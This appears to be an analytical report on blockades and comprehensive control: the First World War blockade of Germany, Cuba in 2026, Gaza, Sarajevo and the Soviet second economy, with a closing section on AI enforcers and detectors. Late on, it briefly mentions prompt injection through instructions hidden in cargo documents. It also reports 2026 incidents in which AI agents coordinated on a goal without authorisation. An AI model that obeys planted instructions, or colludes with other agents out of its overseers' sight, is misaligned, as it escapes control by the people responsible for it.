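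Bankers and shipowners who profited from trade with Germany lobbied the cabinet through the Board of Trade. The Foreign Office passed on complaints from neutral governments. The War Office, which ran the army, had little interest in a plan that gave the army no role, according to *When the world's at stake*, War on the Rocks' review of Lambert's book.

British ownership of a system also did not guarantee that the government controlled it. Lambert suggests that London banks financed much of the trade that reached Germany through Scandinavia in the winter of 1914, and that British ships carried it. If so, some of the leakage ran through the systems that Britain was supposed to be using against Germany. To refuse the ships and the credit, the government would have needed to know what the trade was for and be willing to make British firms stop.

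### Contraband, coal and rations

Britain and its allies gradually built a tighter system. Within about a week of the war starting, they had driven German merchant ships off the oceans. They had captured 245 of the roughly 1,500 ships. Another 1,059 were stuck in neutral ports, and 221 could sail only in the Baltic. The Allies also cut Germany's international telegraph cables. But German importers could still use neutral ships, ports and merchants.

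The navy therefore searched neutral ships for contraband, meaning goods that a country at war may seize on their way to its enemy. The first list, in August 1914, covered arms and other military goods. Food and fuel counted only if they were meant for the German armed forces. Britain added more materials for explosives in December, and in March 1915 the Allies banned all goods going to or coming from Germany.

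Warships patrolled the entrances to the North Sea and sent suspect ships to port, where customs officers checked their cargoes. A committee in London decided whether to release each cargo or send it to a court. The squadron guarding the northern route grew from 8 to 40 ships, but Kramer notes that it still could not have searched every vessel. It depended on informants in banks, insurance firms and ports, who helped the British learn what ships were carrying and who was buying it.

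Britain had made this work harder for itself by arguing for a short list of contraband at an international conference that ended in 1909. It had expected to blockade German ports directly and wanted to protect its own imports in wartime. But in May 1912 the Admiralty decided that mines and submarines made a blockade close to the German coast too dangerous. The main alternative was to search neutral ships, but Britain had not built the organisation to do it well. It also had to persuade neutral countries to accept the longer contraband lists it had opposed.

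Britain used its control of coal supplies to control ships that it did not own. Most steamships burned coal, and many neutral ships bought it from British suppliers along their routes. *Nelson's history of the war*, published during the conflict, describes how Britain refused this coal to put pressure on shipping lines. Many lines that served Scandinavia and the Netherlands then agreed to conditions meant to keep their cargoes from reaching Germany. Britain also made groups of merchants in neutral countries guarantee that their imports would not go on to Germany.

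The Allies then began to ration whole countries. At a conference in Paris in June 1915, the French proposed limiting neutral imports to their pre-war level. Britain later agreed such limits on essential goods with the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden. Under a ration, officials didn't have to prove where each cargo was going, because a country that imported no more than before had less to pass on. Rationing was illegal, according to *Failing to Prepare for the Great War*, and Britain justified such measures as reprisals for Germany's breaches of the law.

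### What still reached Germany

Early in the war, trade shifted almost completely to the open routes. Kramer compares exports from New York in the first year of the war with those in the year before. Exports to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million, while exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million. The rise equaled 99% of the fall. The Scandinavian countries had also lost some of their usual suppliers and may have kept part of the extra goods, so this doesn't prove that 99% of the goods reached Germany. But by mid-1915 the British government could see that its policy was not working properly.

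Some British admirals had predicted this before the war. Arthur Wilson warned that a blockade of Germany's North Sea ports would be "almost useless" if the Netherlands stayed neutral. Edmond Slade, who directed naval intelligence from 1907 to 1909, thought it impossible to stop half the trade of northern Europe just because a small part of it might be going to the enemy.

Searches at sea also missed goods that neutral countries produced themselves. Dutch farmers sold their own food to Germany, and the Netherlands imported food to replace it, so the imports themselves did not have to go to Germany. In the first half of 1916, Dutch food worth about 5 million gold marks reached Germany every day, and may have made up 28.5% of German imports by value. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told a secret meeting that Germany would have lost the war early that year without supplies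 from its neutral neighbours.

Britain persuaded the Dutch to limit these exports by the autumn of 1916. Germany's return to unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917 helped close the remaining gaps, because it endangered Dutch trade and helped bring the United States, the largest neutral supplier, into the war. The United States joined the blockade and from July imposed an almost total embargo on the Netherlands. Dutch food exports to Germany fell to nothing in 1918. Germany's total imports that year were about a fifth of their pre-war volume, so leakage was at most about that much.

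For some goods, the share that got through was far lower. Before the war, Germany imported about 755,000 tons of edible fats and oils a year. One estimate puts the amount that got through the blockade in 1917 at 5,181 tons, or 0.7% of that. The British Empire had supplied almost half of Germany's oil-seeds, and the French colonies in Africa were another major source, so the Allies could cut the supply where it began, before it split into many routes. Kramer argues that much of what Germans called a blockade was a refusal by the Allies to sell their own produce.

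Between 478,500 and 800,000 German civilians died of diseases linked to hunger and malnutrition during the war. It is uncertain how many of these deaths the blockade caused, because German farms also produced less. Two thirds of the men who worked on them joined the army, which also took many of the horses. The area planted with wheat fell by about a third. Germany kept fighting until November 1918, more than a year after its imports of fats had almost stopped, and by then it was also losing on the battlefield.

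The British case partly supports both ideas about joint control. Britain had to restrict neutral ships, merchants and food exports as well as German shipping, as the four-route example suggests. Its refusal of coal shows that controlling one system can bring another under control. But Britain could not pressure the United States in the same way, and the blockade became tightest only after the United States had joined the Allies for its own reasons.

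### What a single controller would escape

A single controller would not have ministries working against each other. This would have saved Britain time, since it had no Ministry of Blockade until February 1916. But the Board of Trade was warning about real costs, which silencing it would not have removed. The controller would still need to know which customers were supplying the target.

Protests from neutral countries matter only if those countries have something the controller needs or fears losing. Under comprehensive control, a country in America's position in 1914 would depend on the controller, so it would have much less power to object. A controller with less reach would still face neutral countries that could threaten it or supply its target, and the United States did both in the first years of the First World War.

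Damage to the controller's own economy is the hardest of these harms to avoid, and controlling more systems can make it worse. Britain earned much of its income from the shipping, banking and insurance that it proposed to use as weapons. A controller that ran these systems everywhere would lose income from every customer it cut off, and perhaps those customers' labour too. It could reduce the loss by cutting off only the target, but in 1914 Britain could not separate Germany's trade from everyone else's.

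## What happened where one power controlled nearly everything?

Even powers with nearly complete control let supplies through, often on purpose. In Cuba, Gaza, Sarajevo and the Soviet Union, much of what people lived on came through exemptions that the controlling power chose to keep, or through its own soldiers, officials and workers. When the controlling power closed nearly every route, as the Soviet government did in parts of the countryside in 1932–33 and Israel did in Gaza in 2025, people starved. The Soviet government got most of what it wanted, but Israel did not get its demands met during the closure.

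### Cuba's fuel in 2026

Cuba needs about 100,000 barrels of oil a day. It produces 27,000, according to UA.News' *US sold $230 million worth of fuel to Cuban companies* (2026), or about 40,000, according to Gulf News' *Starved of fuel, Cubans scramble to make ends meet* (2026). Venezuela supplied Cuba with oil under a barter deal for more than 25 years, according to Qazinform's *U.S. allows Venezuelan oil resales to Cuba’s private sector*. Those supplies ended in January 2026, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Washington took control of the country's oil exports.

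On 29 January President Donald Trump signed an order aimed at Cuba's other suppliers. According to the Federal Register's *Addressing Threats to the United States by the Government of Cuba* (2026), it allowed him to put an extra tariff on goods from any country that provided Cuba with oil, even through intermediaries. Trump accused Cuba of hosting a Russian intelligence facility and supporting groups such as Hezbollah, and said the United States wanted peaceful change and democracy there. WLRN's *U.S. Coast Guard and Mexican Navy stop illegal fuel shipment to Cuba* (2026) reports that Cuba's foreign minister called the policy an illegal "energy blockade".

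The tariff threat was a secondary sanction, and Mexico, another large supplier, stopped shipping fuel. In February, the Supreme Court limited Trump's power to impose tariffs, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Eases Licensing Policy On Venezuelan-Origin Oil Bound For Cuba* (2026). But tankers also had to worry about the US Coast Guard. The Maritime Executive's *Russian Oil Tanker Arrives Off Cuba Despite U.S. Ordered Embargo* (2026) describes unconfirmed reports that the Coast Guard chased one small tanker away. Another, carrying Russian diesel, disappeared from tracking in the Atlantic and later anchored off Venezuela.

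Only one large tanker delivered oil to Cuba between December and mid-May. The Russian ship Anatoly Kolodkin docked on 31 March with 730,000 barrels of crude. The Americans had ships nearby and let it through. "We don't mind somebody getting a boatload", Trump said, "because they have to survive", according to RFE/RL's *Sanctioned Russian Oil Tanker Enters Sanctioned Cuba's Waters, Possibly With US Permission*. The White House called the delivery humanitarian and said it would decide on later ships case by case, according to The Maritime Executive's *Sanctioned Russian Tanker Docks in Cuba Bringing Badly Needed Crude Oil*. Averaged over January to mid-May, the cargo came to about 5,400 barrels a day, or 7 to 9% of the gap between what Cuba needs and what it produces.

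On 14 May the energy minister said Cuba had no diesel or fuel oil left. Many parts of Havana had no power for 20 to 22 hours a day, according to The Straits Times' *Cuba has run out of diesel and fuel oil amid US oil blockade* (2026). Cuba had installed 1,300 megawatts of solar power in two years, but the minister said the unstable grid wasted much of it.

The blockade did not cause all of the blackouts. About 40% of Cuba's electricity comes from seven old power plants that run on Cuban oil and often break down. Another 40% comes from small stations that burn imported fuel, and the blockade affected these most, according to Mint's *The US cut Cuba off from the world’s oil*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation. Even in 2025, before the blockade, Cuba generated only half the electricity it needed.

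### American fuel for Cuban firms

The United States then became Cuba's main fuel supplier. Within weeks of the January order, Washington began letting American companies sell fuel to private businesses and individuals in Cuba, but not to the state. The fuel came in small tanks on container ships. In July, Cuba's deputy prime minister acknowledged that the country was receiving fuel in containers and called this an unsustainable way to supply an economy, according to Diario de Cuba's *Cuba 'está recibiendo combustible en contenedores' reconoce alto funcionario del régimen* (2026).

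The monthly totals below come from US government figures in The Rio Times' *US Fuel Sales to Cuba Fall 39% in September* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | US fuel exports to Cuba (barrels) | Barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 210,000 | 7,000 |
| May | 476,000 | 15,400 |
| June | 778,000 | 25,900 |
| July (corrected) | 183,000 | 5,900 |
| August | 562,000 | 18,100 |
| September | 343,000 | 11,400 |

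These figures are unreliable. The July figure was initially 3.2 million barrels because customs officers had entered litres or gallons as barrels, and other months may contain smaller, similar errors. The corrected series totals about 2.4 million barrels by the end of August, but the Journal counted only 1.6 million. Depending on which total is right, American fuel covered about 12–22% of the gap between Cuba's needs and its own production from late February to August. American fuel would be a larger share of Cuba's former imports, because the country was already short of fuel before 2026.

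The controller had approved most of this supply for the people who received it, so it was not leakage. It became leakage when it reached the Cuban state. *U.S. Acknowledges Risk of Cuban Regime Accessing Fuel Meant for Private Sector* (Vasquez, 2026) relays a report that Cimex, a military-owned company, bought fuel from at least 16 private firms and supplied the armed forces ministry. *Fuel Imports Challenge Cuban Government's Claims on Oil Supply* (Rojas, 2026) describes a filling station near the headquarters of State Security, the political police, that supplied American fuel for the agency's motorcycles. Officials in Guantánamo province also said they were considering buying fuel from private firms to keep hospitals, schools and water pumps running.

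Nobody has measured how much fuel the state obtained this way. The State Department said it could not rule out "some diversion". John Kavulich, who heads a council that tracks US trade with Cuba, told the Journal that keeping all fuel from the government would mean stopping all the sales. Although Washington could choose who bought the fuel from American exporters, it could not control resale.

Other fuel evaded the controller altogether. According to The Maritime Executive's *US Coast Guard Has Stopped Vessels Carrying Oil to Cuba* (2026), the Coast Guard stopped a supply ship, the Jaira Provider, carrying about 210,000 gallons, and on 5 September stopped the container ship Grace, which had fuel hidden in its ballast tanks. Tracking data show that Grace left the Cuban port of Mariel in July higher in the water than when it arrived, so it had probably made a delivery there. In October US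 officials announced that they had seized about 620,000 gallons of biodiesel in Florida and Texas bound for Enetec, a sanctioned Cuban state company.

The Jaira Provider's cargo and the biodiesel together come to about 20,000 barrels, less than 1% of the permitted sales. Seizures are weak evidence of how much smugglers delivered, but the ships involved were small. A smuggler would have needed about 146 cargoes the size of the Jaira Provider's to match the Anatoly Kolodkin's.

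Prices fell as more fuel arrived. Exporters told the Journal that their profit margins had dropped from over 50% to about 20% as more of them entered the trade. In Cuba the price of a litre fell from $5 to $2.50 by September, according to a Cuban economist whom Vasquez cites.

The fuel kept cars, lorries and household generators running, but it did not fix the grid. On 30 November the state utility cut power in every hour of the day because it lacked generating capacity, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026). The utility forecast cuts of 1,752 megawatts for the next evening, 63% of peak demand. The United States was still tightening its sanctions in November, when it targeted five Cuban-flagged ships, as PortNews' *US targets five Cuban-flagged ships and four firms in oil sanctions* reports.

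Cuba's government remained in power and had not given in to the main American demand for political change, according to Entrevue's *Cuba under Embargo* (2026). But it legalised private fuel sales, announced an end to universal subsidies and opened more of the economy to private business. The State Department claims credit for what it calls the largest privatisation in Cuba's history. The deputy prime minister denies that pressure had anything to do with the reforms, but a government that could not import fuel had an obvious reason to let private firms import it.

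### Gaza after 2007

Israel had much more direct control over Gaza than the United States had over Cuba. Hamas, an Islamist movement that had won the 2006 Palestinian elections, drove its rival Fatah out of Gaza in June 2007. Israel then restricted almost everything that crossed its border with Gaza, and its navy closed the coast. Egypt kept its own crossing mostly shut. Gaza used Israeli currency, bought much of its electricity from Israel and depended on Israeli networks for international phone and internet connections.

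Israel said its closure of Gaza was meant to stop weapons from entering, end rocket fire and weaken Hamas without causing a humanitarian crisis. Palestinians, many UN officials and human rights groups called it collective punishment of about 1.5 million people. The UN's Palmer inquiry found in 2011 that the naval blockade was a lawful security measure, but a group of UN human rights experts rejected that finding.

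For the first three years, Israel allowed in only goods on an approved list. In 2008, Israeli officials calculated how much food Gaza needed, using a figure of 2,279 calories per person per day. The Israeli rights group Gisha obtained the calculation through the courts in 2012, and Israel said it had never put it into practice. In June 2010, after Israeli soldiers killed activists on a ship trying to break the blockade, Israel gave in to foreign pressure and switched to a list of banned goods.

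Tunnels under the Egyptian border supplied much of what Israel refused to let into Gaza. The journalist Nicolas Pelham reports in his 2012 article *Gaza's Tunnel Phenomenon* that the number of tunnels grew from a few dozen in mid-2007 to at least 500 by the end of 2008, and that the trade grew from about $30 million a year to $36 million a month. Hamas licensed the tunnels and taxed the goods, much as Saddam Hussein's government had profited from smuggling in Iraq. Egyptian officers took bribes to let goods reach the tunnels.

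The UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, concluded in 2015 that more goods had entered Gaza through the tunnels than through the official crossings. It said that rebuilding the 6,000 homes destroyed in the war of 2008–09 would have taken 80 years with the materials Israel allowed in, but took five with tunnel supplies. Smuggled goods were sometimes cheaper than legal ones. Petrol from the tunnels, for example, cost about half as much as Israeli petrol because Egypt subsidised fuel.

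The tunnels stayed open mainly because Egypt did not try hard enough to close them. After the Egyptian army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, it destroyed most of the tunnels, and UN monitors estimated that the number in use fell from about 300 to 10 or fewer within weeks. Hamas lost much of its tax income and struggled to pay its employees. In April 2014 it agreed to hand formal control of government to a joint Palestinian cabinet, but it kept its fighters and went to war with Israel that July. The World Bank estimated in 2015 that the blockade had cut Gaza's economic output by more than half.

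Gaza also lost part of its electricity supply in 2017, when the Palestinian Authority asked Israel to reduce it to put pressure on Hamas. The Authority, which Fatah runs, paid for the electricity Israel sent to Gaza. Israel cut the supply in June, and many households had only about four hours of power a day. In September Hamas dissolved the committee it had set up to govern Gaza, and in November it gave the Authority control of the crossings. Israel restored the supply the following January, but Fatah and Hamas never agreed on who would control Hamas's weapons, and their deal collapsed. The Authority had also cut salaries in Gaza, so the power cuts were only part of the pressure. In both 2014 and 2017, Hamas gave up administrative posts when restrictions tightened but refused to give up its weapons.

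Israel also kept exemptions that helped Hamas. After the 2014 war, it allowed cement into Gaza for approved buyers under a UN monitoring scheme. Some buyers needed money more than cement and sold their share on the black market. From November 2018, Israel let Qatar send $15 million a month into Gaza in cash, partly to pay the salaries of Hamas's civil servants. The Israeli government said this would prevent a humanitarian collapse and keep the border quiet.

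Israel's restrictions on Gaza became almost total after Hamas and its allies attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. Israel stopped food, fuel, water and electricity from entering, and let in the first lorries carrying aid two weeks later. From 2 March to 19 May 2025 it again allowed in no food, fuel or medicine. Israel said that this would force Hamas to free the remaining hostages and that Hamas was stealing aid. UN agencies said they had seen no evidence of large-scale theft.

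During those 11 weeks Hamas freed one living hostage, an American citizen, in a gesture to the United States. In August the IPC, an international body that assesses hunger, found famine in and around Gaza City, and Israel rejected the finding. Hamas released the last 20 living hostages in October 2025 under a ceasefire that also freed Palestinian prisoners and required Israeli troops to withdraw from part of Gaza. The release followed two years of bombing and ground fighting, so we can't infer from it what denial alone would have achieved.

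### The siege of Sarajevo

Bosnian Serb forces surrounded Sarajevo, the capital of Bosnia, from 1992 to 1995. They held the hills and main roads and could cut most of the city's water, gas and electricity. In the summer of 1992 they let UN peacekeepers take over the airport in return for a share of the aid. The airlift was the city's most important lifeline and delivered about 160,000 tonnes of supplies by early 1996.

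The political scientist Peter Andreas describes trade in besieged Sarajevo in his 2008 book *Blue Helmets and Black Markets*. Serb soldiers sold food, fuel and cigarettes across the front line to people their own army was shelling. Some UN peacekeepers sold fuel and other goods from their supplies. Food and weapons also came in through a tunnel, about 800 metres long, that Bosnian soldiers finished under the airport runway in July 1993. Officials and gang leaders on the Bosnian side decided who could use such routes, and many of them grew rich. Residents paid high prices, usually in German marks, so those with savings or relatives abroad ate better.

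Andreas argues that this trade kept the city alive but also helped the siege last so long. Besiegers who profit from a siege have less reason to end it, as do defenders who control the black market. But the Serb forces also had military reasons not to storm the city. They were short of infantry for street fighting, and NATO had threatened to bomb them, so it is hard to say how much the trade prolonged the siege.

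More than 10,000 people died in the siege of Sarajevo, mostly from shelling, sniping and fighting. The Bosnian Serb leaders had made dividing the city one of their war aims in May 1992, but they did not achieve it. NATO air strikes and defeats on the ground brought them to negotiate in 1995, and the peace agreement left almost all of Sarajevo on the Bosnian government's side. They kept a self-governing territory covering 49% of the country, which they had won mainly by force elsewhere.

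### The Soviet second economy

From the 1930s the Soviet state owned nearly all factories, farmland, shops, railways and banks, which was the closest an industrial society came to comprehensive control before computers. The state was also the only legal employer for most people, so it could punish them by firing them. Many Jews who applied to emigrate, for example, lost their jobs and then risked prosecution for "parasitism", the crime of not working.

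People still traded a great deal outside the state plan. The economist Gregory Grossman called this the "second economy" in a 1977 article. The term covered all production and exchange that was either for private gain or knowingly illegal. A farmer legally selling her own tomatoes counted, as did a factory worker selling stolen paint.

Estimates of its size vary widely:

| Researchers | Evidence | Share of household income from private or informal sources |
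|---|---|---|
| Gur Ofer and Aaron Vinokur | Urban families who moved to Israel in the 1970s | about 10–12% |
| Gregory Grossman | Urban emigrants describing the late 1970s | about 30% |
| Byung-Yeon Kim | Official Soviet household surveys, 1969–1990 | about 16% |

Emigrants may not have been typical, since most were Jewish or Armenian and lived in cities, and some came from regions where private trade was unusually common. People answering an official survey had good reason to hide illegal earnings. The true national share was probably between these extremes, but it differed greatly by region. Money income also excludes favours and barter.

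Most illegal goods in the Soviet Union came from the state. Drivers sold petrol from state lorries, shop workers kept scarce goods under the counter for friends, and builders used the state's time and materials for private jobs. The people who were supposed to enforce the state's control over goods often sold them. Buyers used money or relied on favours and connections, which Russians called *blat*.

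Factory managers also broke the rules to meet the state's targets. The economist Joseph Berliner's 1957 book *Factory and Manager in the USSR*, based on interviews with former Soviet managers, describes how they employed agents called *tolkachi*, or "pushers", to travel around the country and bargain for materials that the planners had failed to deliver. Officials knew about the pushers and mostly left them alone, because production would have stopped without them.

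The government also kept a large legal exemption that let collective farmers work small private plots and sell the produce at markets. These plots covered about 3% of farmland but produced roughly a quarter of farm output by value in the 1970s.

In 1932–33 the same government closed such outlets. Officials blacklisted villages that had not delivered enough grain, removed manufactured goods from their shops and banned the villages from trading. In January 1933 the government ordered police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus in search of food. More than 5 million people died in the famine across the Soviet Union. Historians disagree over whether Joseph Stalin set out to destroy Ukrainians as a nation, but most agree that his policies caused the famine or made it far worse.

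The government still allowed one exception. State shops called Torgsin sold food for gold, silver and foreign money. The historian Elena Osokina found that people brought them about 45 tonnes of gold in 1933 alone, much of it as wedding rings, coins and crosses. The government spent the proceeds on imported machinery.

The Soviet government obtained far more from denial than the other controllers did. Peasants gave up their grain, and by 1937 over 90% of peasant households belonged to collective farms. Hunger was again only part of the pressure, because armed police and deportations also forced peasants to comply. They had no outside supplier and could not leave, and the government wanted grain that its officials could take by force. A controller needs much less cooperation to seize goods than to make another government change its policy.

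### Bribes and exemptions

Tighter control makes bribery more profitable, because scarcity raises the price of whatever gets in. Suppose a border officer's job is worth $60,000 more to him than his best alternative, and there is a 10% chance that he will be caught and dismissed if he lets a lorry through. He needs a bribe of more than $6,000. If the cargo costs $10,000 outside and sells for $13,000 inside, the smuggler can't afford the bribe. If a tighter embargo raises the price inside to $30,000, the smuggler can offer up to $20,000. To deter the officer, the controller would then have to raise the chance of catching him to a third, or pay him much more.

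Bribery also limits how much leakage helps the target. The smuggler in this example has to charge at least $16,000 for a $10,000 cargo. Rich customers and governments can pay that. In Sarajevo and the Soviet famine, people with nothing to trade went hungry.

Prisons are an extreme case of control, since staff control every door and search the people and goods that come through. Even so, more than 10% of random drug tests in prisons in England and Wales were positive in the years before the COVID-19 pandemic. Texas stopped prison visits in March 2020 and restricted prisoners' mail, but the Marshall Project and the Texas Tribune reported in 2021 that drugs still got in, and former prisoners and employees blamed staff. A guard who brings in a phone can sell it for many times its price outside. But prisons are weak evidence about whether control can keep out goods needed in bulk, because drugs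 and phones are small and valuable, while guards could not smuggle in enough food to feed a prison.

Leakage through the controller's own staff mattered most in the Soviet Union and Sarajevo. It mattered less in Cuba, where nobody has shown that American officials took bribes, and in Gaza before 2013, where the officers who took bribes were mainly Egyptian. Some routes needed neither bribes nor permission. The besieged side dug the Sarajevo tunnel, and the ship Grace reached Mariel in July although the Coast Guard was looking for ships like it.

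Controllers in all four cases allowed exemptions, but for different reasons. The Soviet government wanted gold and vegetables, the Serb besiegers wanted a share of the aid, Israel wanted a quiet border, and the United States wanted to strengthen private business in Cuba. A controller gives up benefits like these when it closes an exemption, but it loses little by stopping theft or bribery. An enforcer that could not take bribes, such as an automated one, would have stopped the sale of petrol from Soviet lorries, but the Anatoly Kolodkin would still have docked because the US president had decided to let it in.

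## Would an AI controller close the gaps that human enforcers leave?

AI could make enforcement faster and harder to bribe, and could check far more trade than human officials can. It would help less against goods and payments that look legitimate in the records, and it would not remove the profit that tempts coalition members to defect. In published tests, detectors miss a large share of illicit activity, flag many innocent people, or both. A controller that did not care about innocent people could refuse everyone it flagged, and would let less illicit activity through than a government using the same detector. AI is far from this role today, because people still make or can reverse most decisions to cut someone off from electricity, ports or payments.

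### Bribery and slow rules

Software can't be bribed, so a gate that opens only for approved lorries would stop border officers from taking bribes to let others through. But people would still maintain the gate, enter its data and correct its mistakes, so smugglers would try to bribe them instead, just as Russian handlers paid Ukrainians to register Starlink terminals.

Automation leaves fewer people to bribe, but each of them can do more for a smuggler. If a smuggler can afford to pay $20,000 for every lorry that gets through, he can offer up to $20,000 to an officer who lets in one lorry and up to $20 million to an administrator who adds 1,000 lorries to the approved list. But the controller can monitor five administrators much more closely than 500 officers, and it can require two administrators to approve every change. If AI managed the list too, smugglers would have to deceive it, for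 example by hiding instructions in a cargo's documents, since language models sometimes follow instructions in the text they read.

A single controller could also change its rules within minutes. EU sanctions change slowly, partly because all 27 governments must agree. Traders found routes through Russia's neighbours within months, but the EU took a year to restrict the transit of dual-use goods through Russia.

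Speed helps a controller most against evaders it has already identified. Faster stablecoin freezes, for example, would have stopped little of the money that escaped, because most of it had left more than a day before the freezes.

### Finding suspect payments

Human enforcers can examine only a small part of what passes them, but machine learning can score every payment for signs of evasion. *Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested this on simulated data covering 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions. About 1% of the accounts belonged to money-laundering schemes, and each model flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as riskiest.

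Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. The operator of the payment system, which can see payments between banks but knows less about each customer, found 39%. When the banks also received the operator's findings, they found 12% more illicit accounts, which would raise their share from 44% to about 49%. The improvement was 26% for types of laundering absent from the models' training data.

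These figures give some idea of what a controller would gain from seeing the whole financial system. The gain was modest, although a controller that pooled every bank's private records might do better. The models also flagged many innocent people. They flagged about as many accounts as there were illicit ones, so if they missed 56% of the illicit accounts, about 56% of the accounts they flagged were innocent.

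A bank can avoid most false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but it then misses nearly all other laundering. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, tested several models on simulated transactions, of which about 1 in 1,000 was laundering. They set a strict threshold because investigators can review only a few alerts. Their best single model raised 72 alerts among 1.43 million transactions, and 64 of the alerts were correct. If laundering was as common in the test period as in the rest of the data, the model caught about 4 or 5% of it.

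*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) illustrates the opposite choice with insurance claims that were later reported to the authorities for laundering. One model ranked 53% of these claims high enough for investigators to have time to review them. But its average precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, averaged across all possible thresholds, was 1.4%, and the best model reached 2.3%.

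### Finding rerouted goods and disguised ships

Exporters sometimes avoid tariffs the way traders avoid sanctions, by sending goods through a third country. In *Detecting Anti-dumping Circumvention*, Barbaglia, Croux and Wilms (2022) looked for this in goods subject to EU anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports priced unfairly low. For each product, they added up the trade that could have passed from the country of origin to the EU through any third country. They then tested whether this total changed while the duty was in force, compared with the totals for more than 100 unrelated products.

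The method flagged 12 of the 14 products that the EU had investigated for rerouting, but it also flagged two of the four that the EU had not investigated. Those two could be false alarms or evasion that the EU missed, and four products are too few to give a reliable error rate. The world trade data that Barbaglia and colleagues used contain about 1.7 million flows a month, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 17,000 false leads a month. Each lead would consist of a product and its origin, and customs officers would still have to find the shipments.

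Ships are easier to follow because most large ones broadcast their positions. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) analysed broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels in the winter of 2024–25. Its program predicts each ship's next position and flags the ship if its broadcasts place it more than 5 kilometres away, on land or moving faster than 60 knots. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, where nobody had reported false signals, the program typically flagged fewer than 0.1% of vessels.

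But an impossible track does not prove that the crew is cheating. The program found 2,663 vessels with impossible tracks that lasted at least half an hour. By the same strict standard, only 16 sanctioned ships were probably falsifying their own positions, though a looser standard gives 215. Many other ships had picked up fake GPS signals broadcast over a whole area. The cruise ship Astoria Grande, for example, seemed to sail in circles off the Russian port of Sochi. Raymaker and colleagues identify victims by checking whether many ships in an area show false positions at the same time, so a tanker that faked its own position there could be mistaken for a victim. Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *SeaSpoofFinder* and warn that position reports alone cannot show for certain who is responsible.

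### A hundred million shipments

Illicit shipments are rare, so even a very accurate detector flags mostly innocent ones. Suppose 100 million shipments cross a controller's borders in a year and 1 in 10,000 is illicit. A detector that catches 99% of illicit shipments and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones would catch 9,900 of the 10,000 illicit shipments. It would also flag about 1 million innocent ones, or roughly 100 for every illicit one it caught.

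The table compares this imaginary detector with two others that have the error rates found in the payment tests. Shipments differ from payments, so the last two rows are only illustrations. The final column shows how many shipments a smuggler would have to send, on average, for one to arrive.

| Detector | Illicit shipments flagged (of 10,000) | Innocent shipments flagged | Shipments sent per arrival |
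|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary detector | 9,900 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Banks alone in the BIS Innovation Hub test | 4,400 | 570,000 | 1.8 |
| Best single model of Nahimana and Gaba | 450 | 560 | 1.05 |

If the controller seized everything it flagged, the imaginary detector would make smuggled goods about 100 times as expensive. Smugglers might still bring in medicines or computer chips, but not enough food or fuel for a country. A detector as good as the banks' models would less than double the cost, which would hurt the target but not cut it off.

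A government that wanted to spare innocent traders would have to inspect the shipments that the hypothetical detector flagged. At two hours per inspection, this would take about 1,200 full-time officers. A large coalition could afford to employ them, but a million innocent shipments would arrive late.

A controller indifferent to innocent traders could refuse every flagged shipment, which would stop 99% of smuggling but also block 1% of legitimate trade. It could also serve only customers on a whitelist, which would not require a detector.

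Refusing innocent customers can still hurt the controller if it depends on what they produce. Suppose a factory needs 100 different parts, each in its own shipment, and the detector wrongly stops 1% of shipments at random. The chance that all 100 parts arrive on the first attempt is about 37%. The factory can reorder the missing parts, but it will need larger stocks and more time.

The controller would also learn less from its decisions. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains that when a system automatically blocks suspected fraud, it hides evidence of whether it was right. A bank finds out that it approved a fraudulent payment when the victim complains, but no victim comes forward if the bank blocks the payment. This matters because the models in Project Hertha worked best when they learned from confirmed cases. Payment Expert (2025) reports that without regular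 feedback, false positives increased and the model could not adapt to new criminal techniques.

A controller could get feedback by inspecting a random sample of the shipments it flagged, or by letting the sample through and watching where it went. If the hypothetical detector let through 1% of flagged shipments, about 99 illicit ones would arrive. That is a small leak, but the controller would need a way to follow them.

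AI could probably help most with the shortage of investigators. The detectors in the payment tests only score cases, whereas newer AI agents could also investigate them by comparing invoices, company registers and satellite images. Suppose such agents cleared 95% of the innocent shipments that the imaginary detector flagged, but also 5% of the illicit ones. False alarms would fall from 1 million to 50,000, and the system would still stop about 9,400 of the 10,000 illicit shipments. This assumes that the agents' errors are unrelated to the detector's, which may be wrong if both rely on the same forged papers.

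### Would many AI systems act as one?

Coalition members defect because the last few suppliers can charge the highest prices. Automation does not change this incentive. If a trading firm tells an AI system to make as much profit as it legally can, the system has the same reason to supply the target as a human trader would. Defection would stop only if the AI systems put a shared goal ahead of their owners' profits, or if one owner controlled them all.

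Copies of one model might be better than governments at sticking to an agreement. They were trained the same way, so they tend to respond to similar situations in similar ways. Suppose 20 suppliers each have a 95% chance of respecting an embargo. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 respect it is only about 36%. If they all use copies of one model, and the copies always make the same choice, the chance is 95%. But in the other 5% of cases all 20 would break the embargo, and a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool the rest.

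One model might also become very widespread. Duncan Sabien's essay for MIRI points out that each major developer is trying to build the best system, and that AI makes it cheaper to switch suppliers by converting old data and software. Incidents in 2026 also showed that unplanned coordination can happen in practice, when large groups of agents from one developer exchanged messages and pursued a goal together without authorisation, even when the developer meant to keep them apart. But those agents shared a developer and a working environment, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether rival developers' systems would cooperate.

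Copies of one model can also work for opposing sides. A shipping line might tell its copy to refuse sanctioned cargo, while a smuggler tells another copy to get the cargo aboard. If both copies follow instructions, they will work against each other despite their shared training. AI agents can also fail to coordinate even when they share a goal. In 2025, researchers found that teams of AI agents often failed at shared tasks because agents ignored each other's messages or lost track of what they were doing.

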